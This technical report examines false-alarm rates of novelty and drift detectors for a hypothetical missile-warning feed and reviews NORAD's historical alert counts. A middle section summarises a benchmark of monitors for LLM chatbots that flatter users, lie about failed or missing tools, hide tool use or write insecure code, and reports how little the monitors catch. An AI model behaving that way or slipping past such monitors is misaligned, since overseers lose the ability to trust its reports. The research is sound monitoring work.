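FPR95 is 10% because the detector missed 100 of the 1,000 novel inputs. The false flags are the 50 familiar inputs in the row above. Even a better detector would produce 50 false flags here, because the definition of FPR95 fixes α at 5%.

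In OOD-RL-Bench an anomaly is the positive case. The threshold has to catch 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The same bell-curve detector would give:

| Threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar inputs | **100** | 900 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar inputs | 950 | 50 |

FPR95 is again 10%, because the two bell curves have the same width, but this time it is the false flag rate. On the 10-second feed, the first table's threshold would produce 432 false flags a day and the second's would produce 864. A buyer who saw only an FPR95 of 10% couldn't tell which number to expect.

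Yamada and colleagues cite results on OpenOOD in which detectors missed 32% to 91% of unfamiliar images while flagging one familiar image in 20. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. If a new method cut the misses to zero, its developers could raise the threshold to reduce the false flags, but a score measured at one threshold doesn't show how far they could raise it.

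Some papers mix the conventions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for data in the form of networks, uses "FPR" in one formula for the share of familiar inputs flagged and "FPR95" in another for the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark on medical images, treats unfamiliar images as the positive class but measures the false positive rate at the point where the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. By that definition the rate would always be 5%, so the reported rate is presumably the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

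The mix of inputs can also inflate a detector's precision, as Erbacher complained. When half the inputs are unfamiliar, as in the *ProtoGCD* tests, 95% of the flags in the first table are correct, compared with 0.006% on the feed. The survey on graphs therefore reports precision separately for each share of unfamiliar inputs.

### What detectors catch at stricter thresholds

The 0.5% figure comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests software that monitors AI chatbot conversations for unsafe behavior. They trained a classifier, called a guard model, to recognize unsafe conversations, but kept seven kinds of failure out of its training data, including extreme flattery and lying about a failed task. They then added a novelty detector to see whether it would help catch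 those failures.

They added a weighted novelty score to the guard model's score and set the threshold on the total so that only a chosen share α of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations exceeded it. The novelty detector with the largest effect used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the reference data and gives extra weight to directions in which those data vary little.

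| α | Failures caught by guard model alone | With Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% |

The novelty detector added 12 percentage points at an α of 2% but only about one point at 0.5%. (The paper's main results give 44.8% instead of 43.1% for the combination at 1%, which doesn't change the pattern.) A warning system would need a far lower α, about 16,000 times lower than 0.5% to limit the 10-second feed to one false flag a year. The trend might not continue that far, and missile data might separate more cleanly than conversations do. But in this test, most of the benefit disappeared at false flag rates still far too high for constant monitoring.

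Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space metrics for Complex-Valued VAE out-of-distribution detection under radar clutter*, trained a neural network on radar echoes from the sea with no ships in them. The network compresses each echo **x** and rebuilds it as **x̂**, and the novelty score is the rebuilding error, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖². A ship's echo should be harder to rebuild because the network was not trained on any. The researchers set the threshold on 5,000 ship-free samples so that the false flag rate α was 1%, and measured how strong a target's echo had to be for the detector to find it.

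On simulated echoes, this score beat the other novelty scores and an established statistical radar detector. It did less well on real recordings, which a South African research council made in 2006 and 2007. There, the rebuilding error kept a slight lead on average for targets moving toward or away from the radar. For targets with no such motion, it did markedly worse, and the established detector did best. In a follow-up, *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) adjusted each echo for the sea conditions around it and combined the network with an established detector. They report that the network alone caught more targets than the established methods at the same false alarm rate, especially after the adjustment.

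These results suggest that novelty detection can work on real military-style sensor data. But a flag in these tests means "something other than sea", so it signals a possible target rather than a classifier that may be unreliable. A false flag rate of 1% per echo would also be far too high for a radar that scored 1,000 echoes a second, because it would raise 10 false flags every second.

A strict threshold can also make a detector slow. On the moon lander, the detector with the best average AUROC predicts the lander's next state and scores the size of the error. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score it had given to held-out normal data. It took an average of 272 time steps to flag a fault after it began, counting flights it never flagged as the maximum of 334. A detector with a slightly lower AUROC and a looser threshold took 49. For the enlarged movements, the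 delays were 297 and 27 steps, although the two detectors had nearly the same AUROC.

### Thirty days with nothing to find

To measure how many false alarms a detector raises when left running, a tester has to fix its threshold and then feed it data in which nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, did this in July with drift detectors. These compare a batch of recent inputs with the reference data and raise an alarm if the two differ. A novelty detector scores inputs one at a time instead, but both kinds of detector have many chances to be wrong.

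Singh used about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age, and simulated 30 days of monitoring. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh ran each setting five times with different random seeds. The worst performer was the population stability index, or PSI, a measure that banks commonly use. It sorts a feature's values into bins, here 10 of them, and compares the share *p* of the new batch in each bin with the share *q* of the reference data:

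PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The alarm sounds when the index passes 0.2, a standard industry setting.

| Records in each daily batch | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

Small batches fail because of chance. A batch of 50 puts only five records in each bin on average, so a difference of one or two records changes a bin's share a lot. When nothing has changed, the index for one feature averages roughly 9/*n* for a batch of *n* records. That is 0.18 for 50 records, just under the alarm level, and 0.045 for 200.

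A warning center could easily make this mistake. At Buckley's old count of about 22 infrared events a day, collecting 200 events would take nine days. If Singh's result carried over, an engineer who ran the index on each day's events would get a false alarm almost every day. Waiting nine days for a full batch would prevent the false alarms but would be far too slow for anything except maintenance.

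The other drift detectors raised far fewer false alarms. Three statistical tests raised them on fewer than one day in 30 on average at every batch size. But one of the three, maximum mean discrepancy, also missed every change that Singh later introduced, even a 20-year shift in the ages in the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one feature at a time, detected that shift on 90% of the days.

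Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy that makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests, with a substantial reduction in false alarms. The paper's own data don't support this claim. In the appendix, the false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three statistical tests at all 10 batch sizes. The paper also lists a corrected threshold of 0.007, which would be right for seven features, but dividing 0.05 by 14 features gives about 0.0036. Even the uncorrected counts look too low, since one test with a 5% false alarm rate should go off on an average of 1.5 days in 30, and none of the averages exceeds 0.6. The PSI results don't depend on the correction and are easier to trust.

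These results come from census records, and random draws from a fixed table have no weather, sensor faults or bursts, so real monitoring would probably be harder. The zeros in the last row come from only 150 days of testing, in five runs of 30 days. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 2% of days, or about seven false alarms a year.

Mittag and colleagues also found that one of their detectors tended to give higher scores late in a normal flight than early in it. When they falsely labeled the later part of normal flights as faulty, the detector achieved an AUROC of 81%. When they compared scores only from the same moments of flight, its average AUROC across the nine faults fell from 90% to 54%, barely better than guessing. Scores on a warning feed might similarly vary with the time of day or the season.

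### Harmless novelties in Swahili

In the MOOD benchmark, Feng and colleagues also tested their monitors on a harmless novelty. They machine-translated 500 safe, familiar conversations into Swahili, so only the language was unusual. They kept the threshold at an α of 1% on familiar conversations.

The guard model alone flagged none of the 500 Swahili conversations. Together with the Mahalanobis detector, it flagged 492 (98.4%). Feng and colleagues call these false positives because the conversations were safe, but as novelty flags they were correct, since Swahili was unlike the detector's reference data. With another novelty score, based on how improbable a conversation's words are according to a language model, the figure was 10.9%. The number of flags on harmless novelties therefore depends heavily on what the detector measures, and engineers can't work it out from α.

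The Mahalanobis detector reacted strongly to Swahili but was poor at finding dangerous novelties. The same combination, at the same threshold, caught 1.8% of the conversations in which the chatbot wrote insecure computer code, 2.7% of those in which it lied about tools that were missing or had failed, and 8.5% of those in which it hid its use of a tool. A crew with a detector like this would receive many flags about unimportant things while missing nearly all cases of some dangerous ones.

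When Feng and colleagues added 20 of the harmless Swahili samples to the detector's reference data, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average share of real failures caught stayed at 44.8%. The original reference data probably varied so little in the direction that separates Swahili from English that the detector's distance measure placed any Swahili conversation extremely far away. The 20 samples were enough to widen the normal range in that direction.

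This is encouraging for a warning system that keeps encountering the same harmless novelty, such as the exhaust of a new commercial rocket. But the remaining 7.6% is well above the 1% for familiar conversations, and Swahili is an easy case because all the samples differ from the reference data in the same way. Someone also has to confirm that the samples are harmless before adding them. That took no effort for Swahili translations of safe conversations, but 20 examples of a rare atmospheric event could take years to collect.

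### How little ordinary data the tests contain

These tests are very small compared with constant monitoring. The threshold in MOOD is based on 2,160 familiar conversations, as many inputs as the 10-second feed delivers in six hours. The 5,000 radar samples correspond to 14 hours of the feed, and the moon lander's 30 normal flights, at no more than 500 time steps each, correspond to less than two days. Even if a detector raised no flags on 5,000 familiar inputs, the upper limit on α by the rule of three would be 0.06%, which still allows about 1,900 false flags a year.

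The familiar inputs in a test usually come from the same collection as those used to set the threshold. MOOD uses the same conversations for both, so its α is exactly 1% by design. A live system would have to apply a threshold set on last year's data to this year's, with new weather and aging sensors, and none of these tests measured α under those conditions.

No known published test covers years of real data from missile-warning or air-defence sensors, or reports false novelty flags on infrared data from a warning satellite. Long records of spacecraft health do exist, but they describe the satellite's own condition rather than what its sensors detect. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) uses real recordings of this kind from three missions, and notes that such data can span years and thousands of channels per satellite. A military that has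 archived its sensor data could run the missing test by replaying several years of it through a detector whose threshold was set using only data from earlier years.

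## Ways to reduce false flags and what each costs

Engineers can reduce false flags by requiring more evidence before the system alerts anyone, but the system will then miss more of the inputs it should flag or flag them later. They can also update the detector as it processes more ordinary data, but this can lead it to treat inputs it should flag as normal. Grading the alarms or sending them to a log changes what the crew sees, but not how many flags the detector raises.

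### A stricter threshold

The bell-curve detector's two curves overlap, with their centers 2.9 standard deviations apart, so a stricter threshold reduces false flags but adds misses. The table shows the effect of each tightening on the 10-second feed, with 10 unfamiliar inputs a year.

| Change in α | False flags avoided per year | Extra misses per year | False flags avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
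| 5% to 1% | 126,144 | 1.7 | 72,000 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 28,382 | 2.9 | 9,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 2,838 | 2.2 | 1,300 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 284 | 1.2 | 230 |

The first reductions in α lose fewer detections per false flag removed than the last one does. At an α of 0.01%, the crew would get 315 false flags a year, less than one a day, and the detector would catch about two of the 10 unfamiliar inputs. The crew could probably manage that load. Reducing α further would remove most of it, but would also lose more than half of the remaining detections.

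Catching 90% of unfamiliar inputs at a false-flag rate (α) of one in a million would require the score curves for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be 6.0 standard deviations apart. Engineers could try to find a better novelty score or combine several looks at the same scene. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores from five looks shrinks the random variation by a factor of √5, which puts the curves 6.5 standard deviations apart and raises detection to 96%. But the unfamiliar object has to stay in view for all five looks.

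### Three flags in a row

A repetition rule, which is a simpler way to combine looks, alerts the crew only after a set number of consecutive flags. If α is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of three false flags in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The feed would then produce about three false alarms a year instead of 31,536 false flags.

That result depends almost entirely on false flags being independent of each other. Suppose α is still 1% overall, but after each false flag, the next input has a 50% chance of being falsely flagged too. False flags then come in runs that average two, so there are 15,768 runs a year. A quarter of them reach three flags, which gives about 3,900 alarms a year, or nearly 11 a day. The table counts each run as one alarm.

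| Flags in a row required | False alarms per year, independent errors | False alarms per year, each false flag makes the next 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,221 | 15,768 |
| 2 | 312 | 7,884 |
| 3 | 3 | 3,942 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 986 |

With this dependence, engineers would have to require 13 flags in a row, over two minutes, to cut alarms to about four a year. Even 13 may be too few, because a bank of cloud usually affects more than two looks in a row.

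The rule also reduces detections. If the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs at this α and an object is in view for exactly three looks, the chance of three flags is 0.9³, or 73%, provided the detections are independent. For the bell-curve detector, which catches only 73% of single inputs at an α of 1%, the chance is 38%. If the object stays in view for six looks, there are more chances to meet the rule, and the 73% rises to 95%. Dependence between detections can also raise the chance of an alarm, because an object that scores high once will probably score high again. But an object in view for only two looks can never set off the alarm.

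Waiting for three flags adds 20 seconds, which is tolerable in a six-minute flight. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* supports some waiting when attackers are rare. In its simulations, calculating how long to wait before acting on an alarm worked better than "m-strike" rules, which trigger action after a fixed number of alarms. A warning crew has less time than a network administrator, so the best waiting time would be shorter.

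### Adding up the evidence

A repetition rule ignores how far each score lies above or below the threshold. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, uses that information by keeping a running total. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of such tests, give the update as

*Wₙ* = max(*Wₙ₋₁* + ln[*f₁*(*xₙ*)/*f₀*(*xₙ*)], 0)

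Here *f₀* is the distribution of scores before a change and *f₁* the distribution after it. The logarithm is positive when the latest score *xₙ* fits *f₁* better than *f₀*, and the alarm sounds when the total *W* reaches a threshold *b*. If scores average 0 before the change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, the logarithm is *xₙ* − 0.5. A typical score then lowers the total by 0.5 before the change, though never below zero, and raises it by 0.5 afterward, so the total climbs to the threshold.

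Engineers measure the false alarms of such a test by its average run length, the mean number of inputs before an alarm if nothing ever changes. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proposed in 1971 to fix a minimum average run length and then make the worst-case delay as short as possible. He proved that Page's test comes close to the shortest possible delay when the run length is long. For long run lengths, that delay is roughly

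delay in inputs ≈ ln(average run length) / *D*

where *D* is the information per input, the average amount by which the total rises after the change. Its unit is the nat, which is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. In the example above, *D* is 0.5 nats. Xie and colleagues illustrate a much smaller change, a rise of only a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody could see in a plot of the data. That change provides 0.005 nats per input.

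| False alarms on the 10-second feed | Delay at 0.5 nats | Delay at 0.005 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| One a day | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| One a year | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| One a year from 20 such feeds together | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

Cutting false alarms from one a day to one a year adds only two minutes to the delay at 0.5 nats, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length. No single-input threshold can reduce false alarms this much with so little added delay. At one false flag a year, a single threshold on the bell-curve detector's scores catches only 2% of unfamiliar inputs, so it would take about eight minutes on average to notice a lasting change, even if the scores were independent. CUSUM would take about 35 seconds, although the formula is less accurate for such short delays.

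CUSUM loses this advantage when the novelty is a single odd input. For one false alarm a year, the threshold *b* is about 15, and a single input could raise the sum from zero to that level only if it scored 15.5 standard deviations above normal. Xie and colleagues report that a Shewhart chart, which tests only the current input, has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. A single-input threshold therefore suits an unfamiliar rocket that is in view for one or two looks, while CUSUM suits an aging sensor or a lasting change in traffic. A five-minute delay would use up most of a six-minute flight, and *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the classical criteria may be inappropriate when a change is brief and late detection counts as a miss.

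Engineers using CUSUM must also specify *f₁*, the distribution of scores after the change, although nobody knows what the next novelty will look like. If they design the test for a rise of one standard deviation and the real rise is 0.4 standard deviations, the total still falls by an average of 0.1 per input, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. The test also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a new satellite that shifted every score would set it off within minutes.

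### A limit on false alarms over a detector's lifetime

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, however high its threshold. A test martingale can, in theory, limit the chance of ever raising one. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the martingale as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data have changed.

For each new input, the software first computes a p-value by ranking how strange the input is among all those so far, with ties broken at random. The strangest inputs get the lowest p-values. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they are not evenly spread. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.01 raises it by 49% and a p-value of 0.99 cuts it by 49%. When the inputs are exchangeable,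 the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the capital is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

A gambler who makes only fair bets is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise:

P(capital ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the detector's entire life. With the simple bet, 12 inputs in a row with p-values of 0.01 are enough to set it off, which takes two minutes on the feed.

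Vovk and colleagues tested the idea on wine data. They trained prediction software on white wines, ran the martingale on more white wines, and then switched to reds. One version measured how far each wine lay from its nearest neighbor in the training data, much as a novelty detector might. It raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. On the 10-second feed, 29 inputs would arrive in just under five minutes.

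The longer nothing happens, the longer the test takes to detect a change, because betting against evenly spread p-values typically loses nearly all the capital. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million inputs was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. The feed delivers that many inputs in 116 days. If a real change came then, the capital would need 27 hours to reach 100, even if every bet multiplied it by 1.5, the maximum.

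To avoid this, Vovk and colleagues also compare the current capital with its earlier values, as CUSUM does, so that old losses no longer matter. This gives up the lifetime limit and guarantees only an average time between false alarms, and the actual times can vary widely. When they set a related test, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, for an average of at least a million inputs, a quarter of the false alarms came within about 320,000 inputs, or 37 days on the feed.

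Ville's limit also fails if the inputs aren't exchangeable, and the order of inputs on a warning feed matters a great deal. Summer follows spring, sunlight returns at the same angle each day, and two looks 10 seconds apart show the same cloud. A gambler could build up large winnings from any of these patterns even if no new type of missile appeared. Replacing a sensor would break the exchangeability assumption abruptly.

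The limit can fail badly, as Han, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this month in *The Premise Is the Problem*. They applied a test martingale to the errors of software that forecasts data such as weather, electricity use and road traffic. With the alarm set at 20, at most nine of the 180 runs (5%) should have crossed it if the errors had been exchangeable, but all 180 did.

Real data may contain real changes, so Han and colleagues also ran a simulation in which nothing changed. When each score covered 96 fresh random values, two or three of 60 runs crossed the alarm level, in line with Ville's limit of three. When neighboring scores shared 95 of their 96 values, as they would in a forecast updated at every step, 58 or 59 runs crossed it, nearly all because of the overlap alone.

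When Han and colleagues spaced out the inputs by keeping only every 96th score from the real data, the share of crossings fell to 3–4%, from about 65% in their comparison data. They don't claim that this restores the guarantee. On the 10-second feed, the same spacing would leave one input every 16 minutes, and a delay of 29 inputs would grow from five minutes to nearly eight hours. Spacing also doesn't correct for seasonal changes. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), a theoretical paper, still typically assumes independent observations.

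Another approach is to make the test itself tolerate harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, a standard martingale may sound an alarm, even though the training data cover young adults well and their risk is easy to predict. *WATCH* gives more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones, so that the p-values stay evenly spread under a mild shift. Patients much older than any in the training data would still set off the alarm.

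A weighted test could suit a change of season that the reference data already include, but a new rocket's exhaust would still be unfamiliar. Engineers would also have to estimate the weights correctly. The test uses the true outcome for each case, such as whether a patient developed sepsis, but a warning center would often learn an object's true identity late, if at all.

### Learning from cleared flags

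If reviewers find that a flagged input was harmless, engineers can use that finding to improve the detector. Feng and colleagues did so by adding 20 Swahili conversations to their reference data, which removed most of the flags on that language. Yamada and colleagues use people's decisions both to retrain the novelty score and to move the threshold.

In tests on images, the system retrained its score once it had collected enough unfamiliar examples, and set the threshold to keep misses below 5%. With one starting score, this raised the share of familiar images that passed without a flag by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone.

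The method is far less attractive on a warning feed. One in five of the test inputs was unfamiliar, so the 100 unfamiliar examples needed for an early update arrived after about 500 inputs. The feed has 10 unfamiliar inputs a year, so it would take 10 years to supply them. Until the system has enough unfamiliar examples to set a safe threshold, it also flags everything, and a crew would have to review 8,640 inputs a day. Even afterwards, checking a random 20% of the unflagged inputs, as in the tests, would mean about 1,700 reviews a day. Engineers could reduce the load by scoring only the events that earlier software had picked out, or by checking a much smaller sample, but a smaller sample would take longer to reveal misses.

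Learning from past novelties can also make a detector worse at detecting new ones. When Yamada and colleagues switched to unfamiliar images that were harder to recognize, misses rose above the 5% limit until the system adapted. In one of these tests, the retrained score initially missed more than a fixed score did, because it had specialized in the old images.

Methods that add cleared objects to the reference data assume that the human labels are correct. A tired reviewer who clears flags out of habit could clear a flag on a dangerous object. If engineers then added that object to the reference data, the detector would probably treat the next one as familiar, and reviewers would have no second chance to correct the mistake. Alarm fatigue could therefore cause the detector to miss novel objects, as well as causing reviewers to ignore flags.

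### Detectors that update themselves

Removing the human reviewer saves work but makes errors much harder to stop. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors that update themselves without labels. One type keeps a dictionary of supposedly unfamiliar inputs and gives a higher novelty score to anything that resembles them. It adds the strangest-looking inputs from each batch, always the same share of the batch, even if the whole batch is familiar. Familiar inputs added by mistake raise the scores of similar ones, so the detector adds more of those from the next batch.

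The tests covered 96 combinations of data and software, using images, text and documents. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, familiar inputs soon made up more than 90% of the dictionary. In streams with at most 10% unfamiliar inputs, updating the detector lowered its AUROC by an average of 16 points. When the tests were repeated with new random seeds, the drop was 11 points. When only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and these came in bursts, updating made detection worse in all 96 combinations.

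Balachandran describes the process with a simple equation. If *ρ* is the share of the dictionary that is wrong, then the share of new additions that are wrong is about

*q*(*ρ*) = *a* + *bρ*

where *a* is the error rate with a clean dictionary and *b* measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. When *b* is below 1, the dictionary settles where the two shares are equal, at *ρ* = *a*/(1 − *b*), or at 100% if that is lower. Across all the tests, *a* was about 0.048 and *b* about 0.947. Only about 5% of additions to a clean dictionary would be wrong, but the feedback would eventually raise the wrong share to about 91%.

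The results differed from these averages when unfamiliar inputs were rare, as they are in early warning. With 1% unfamiliar inputs, *a* was 0.94 and *b* was 0.03. The detector had to add a fixed quota of inputs to its dictionary, so the dictionary filled with familiar ones because there was little else to add. Feedback had little effect. Far fewer than 1% of the inputs in a warning feed are unfamiliar, so a fixed quota would do even more damage there.

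The proposed safeguard, WARDEN, has no quota. Before the detector goes into use, engineers set aside a reserve of familiar inputs that never changes. To enter the dictionary, a candidate must rank as more novel than about 99.4% of this reserve on the original novelty score, and the requirement is stricter when a batch contains few strong candidates. This decision doesn't use the dictionary, so earlier mistakes can't cause later ones. In the main tests, at most 11.1% of the dictionary was wrong, and the detector flagged an average of 5.6% of familiar inputs, against a target of 10%.

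WARDEN made updating safe, but the dictionary's median contribution to detection was zero. Balachandran split the permitted false flags between the original score and the dictionary, and the detector caught 11 percentage points fewer unfamiliar inputs than it would have if all the false flags had been allotted to the original score. The theoretical limit on the dictionary's errors assumes a steady supply of additions, so it is weak for a feed with 10 unfamiliar inputs a year.

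An enemy could also exploit the reserve. When Balachandran altered unfamiliar inputs to closely resemble examples in the reserve, detection fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The false flag rate stayed below its target, so a crew that judged the detector by that rate would not have noticed the failure.

Leaving the detector alone can also produce more false flags than intended. Balachandran found that thresholds set on training data flagged 19.4% of later familiar inputs instead of the intended 10%. If the same ratio held on the feed, an α of 1% would produce about 61,000 false flags a year, not 31,536. A second method, CDC, resets the threshold using recent unlabeled inputs, allowing for the unfamiliar ones among them. Where the threshold had drifted, CDC cut the false flag rate to 4.2%, but it made only about two-thirds of the detections an ideal threshold would have made.

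Some of that loss is unavoidable without labels. When scores rise, the software can't distinguish a change in familiar inputs from the arrival of unfamiliar ones that resemble the strangest familiar ones. Suppose 20 of the 180 inputs during a half-hour raid are unfamiliar but hard to distinguish in this way. If the detector treated the raid as normal and reset its threshold to flag 1% of inputs, it would flag about two and miss at least 18 of the 20. This is the worst case, and novelties with extreme scores would be easier to separate. But a wrong reset would do the most harm during an attack, when many unfamiliar objects might arrive together.

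Han and colleagues measured a similar effect in forecasting. They introduced a lasting change and ran a change detector on the errors of two versions of the software, one fixed and one that kept adapting. The detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs on the fixed version but in none of the 45 runs on the adapting version, because that version had already adjusted to the change. A warning center that updates its detector could therefore also run an unchanged copy. The copy would raise more false flags as the data drifted, so engineers rather than the crew would have to review its flags.

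## What the records of missile and air warning systems show

American missile-warning crews handled frequent, mostly harmless alerts long before anyone proposed a novelty detector, and the US military counted those alerts. In the first half of 1980, duty officers stopped about 12 times a day to judge unusual data. The counts show roughly how many alerts a warning system handled for years, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the crews kept paying attention.

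### Three levels of conference

Four command posts received the warning data in 1980: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland. When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, the posts conferred. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of formal conference.

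The lowest level was the missile display conference, in which duty officers at the four posts evaluated the data together. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed. This brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions such as preparing aircraft to take off. The highest level, the missile attack conference, included the president. No one had called one by the time of the senators' report in October 1980.

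The longest series of figures is in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who obtained the data from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
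| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The 1979 row matches the senators' report, which also covers the first half of 1980 separately. In those six months the posts held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 more to evaluate possible threats. Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in early 1980. Conferences to evaluate possible threats rose from about one every five days in 1979 to five a week by 1983.

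Marsh gives three reasons for the increase. New and more sensitive sensors needed calibration and testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a display conference. None of these means the equipment was getting worse.

The routine load in 1983 was nine calls a day, close to the 8.6 false flags a day that a novelty detector with a false flag rate α of 0.1% would produce on the 10-second feed. So a warning system has operated with that many interruptions for years. But a duty officer in 1983 usually had something physical to identify, such as a launch or a reflection, and could learn from the answer. A false novelty flag on a familiar missile would give the officer nothing new to find and would add to the existing calls.

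### What set off the calls

Hart and Goldwater state that each of the 3,703 routine conferences of 1979 and early 1980 followed either a real detection of some physical phenomenon or a change to the sensors, so the total is not a count of false reports of a Soviet attack. The command posts called some of the conferences in advance, because moving or reconfiguring a sensor might make it produce unusual data.

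Most of these calls were therefore closer to nuisance alarms than to false alarms in the strict sense. The senators counted failures of computers and communications equipment separately. Nobody had kept records of these failures before June 1980, but NORAD spokesmen thought they caused false information to be sent out two or three times a year. If that estimate is right, routine calls outnumbered such failures by about 1,000 to one, and better electronics would have prevented hardly any of the crews' interruptions.

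The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had four different causes.

| Date | Cause, according to Hart and Goldwater |
|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | The Mount Hebo radar reported a rocket body in a decaying orbit as a launch |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated data entered the NORAD computer system and looked like a mass attack |
| March 15, 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in troop training |
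| June 3, 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted messages between command posts |

In the March 1980 case the missiles were real, though Odom counted two, not four. His memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), written as military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, explains that launches from that site were not unusual. But the computed "fan" of places where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when the impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

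The missile was a known kind of object on an apparently alarming course. A novelty detector that used only its heat signature would probably not have flagged it. Marsh nevertheless counts all six threat assessment conferences of 1978 to 1980 as false alarms, and writes that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of them. That can't be right for March 1980, and at Mount Hebo the sensor site itself reported a launch.

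The official cause of the Mount Hebo alarm was also in doubt at first. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a decaying Soviet space object had come to look like a less probable cause, partly because the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, the senators attributed the alarm to a rocket body. If they were right, the software had failed to make that distinction.

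Even the number of threat assessment conferences is an imperfect measure of how seriously the crews took the data. On June 3, 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called one after all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. On October 3, 1979, the crew may have called too low a level. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer should technically have started a "NUCFLASH" call, which would have brought in the secretary of defense, and that the crew had considered it. The senators' list of three levels doesn't mention such a call.

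### Two other published counts

Writers on nuclear accidents often give higher or lower figures for the same period. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on the policy of launching missiles on warning, cites the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, which reported 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" from 1977 through 1984. The group said more than 5% were serious enough to need a second look.

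The total of 20,784 was probably a count of routine display conferences. The routine column in Marsh's table adds up to 17,796 for 1977 to 1983, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, a normal figure for those years. The conferences on possible threats add up to 999, or 5.6% of the routine total, which fits "more than 5%". The match isn't proof, because the table stops before 1984. But if the 20,784 were routine conferences, the phrase "false indications of missile attacks" is badly wrong, because routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. The 5% would also be in addition to the 20,784.

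The smaller numbers come from research on nuclear war by mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often a false alarm might lead the United States or Russia to launch. Its *Appendix and Supplement* gives a range of 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year between 1977 and 1983. The range comes from an earlier paper by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, and both ends match figures in the possible-threat column of Marsh's table. It therefore leaves out routine missile display conferences. With those included, the total for 1983 was 3,549.

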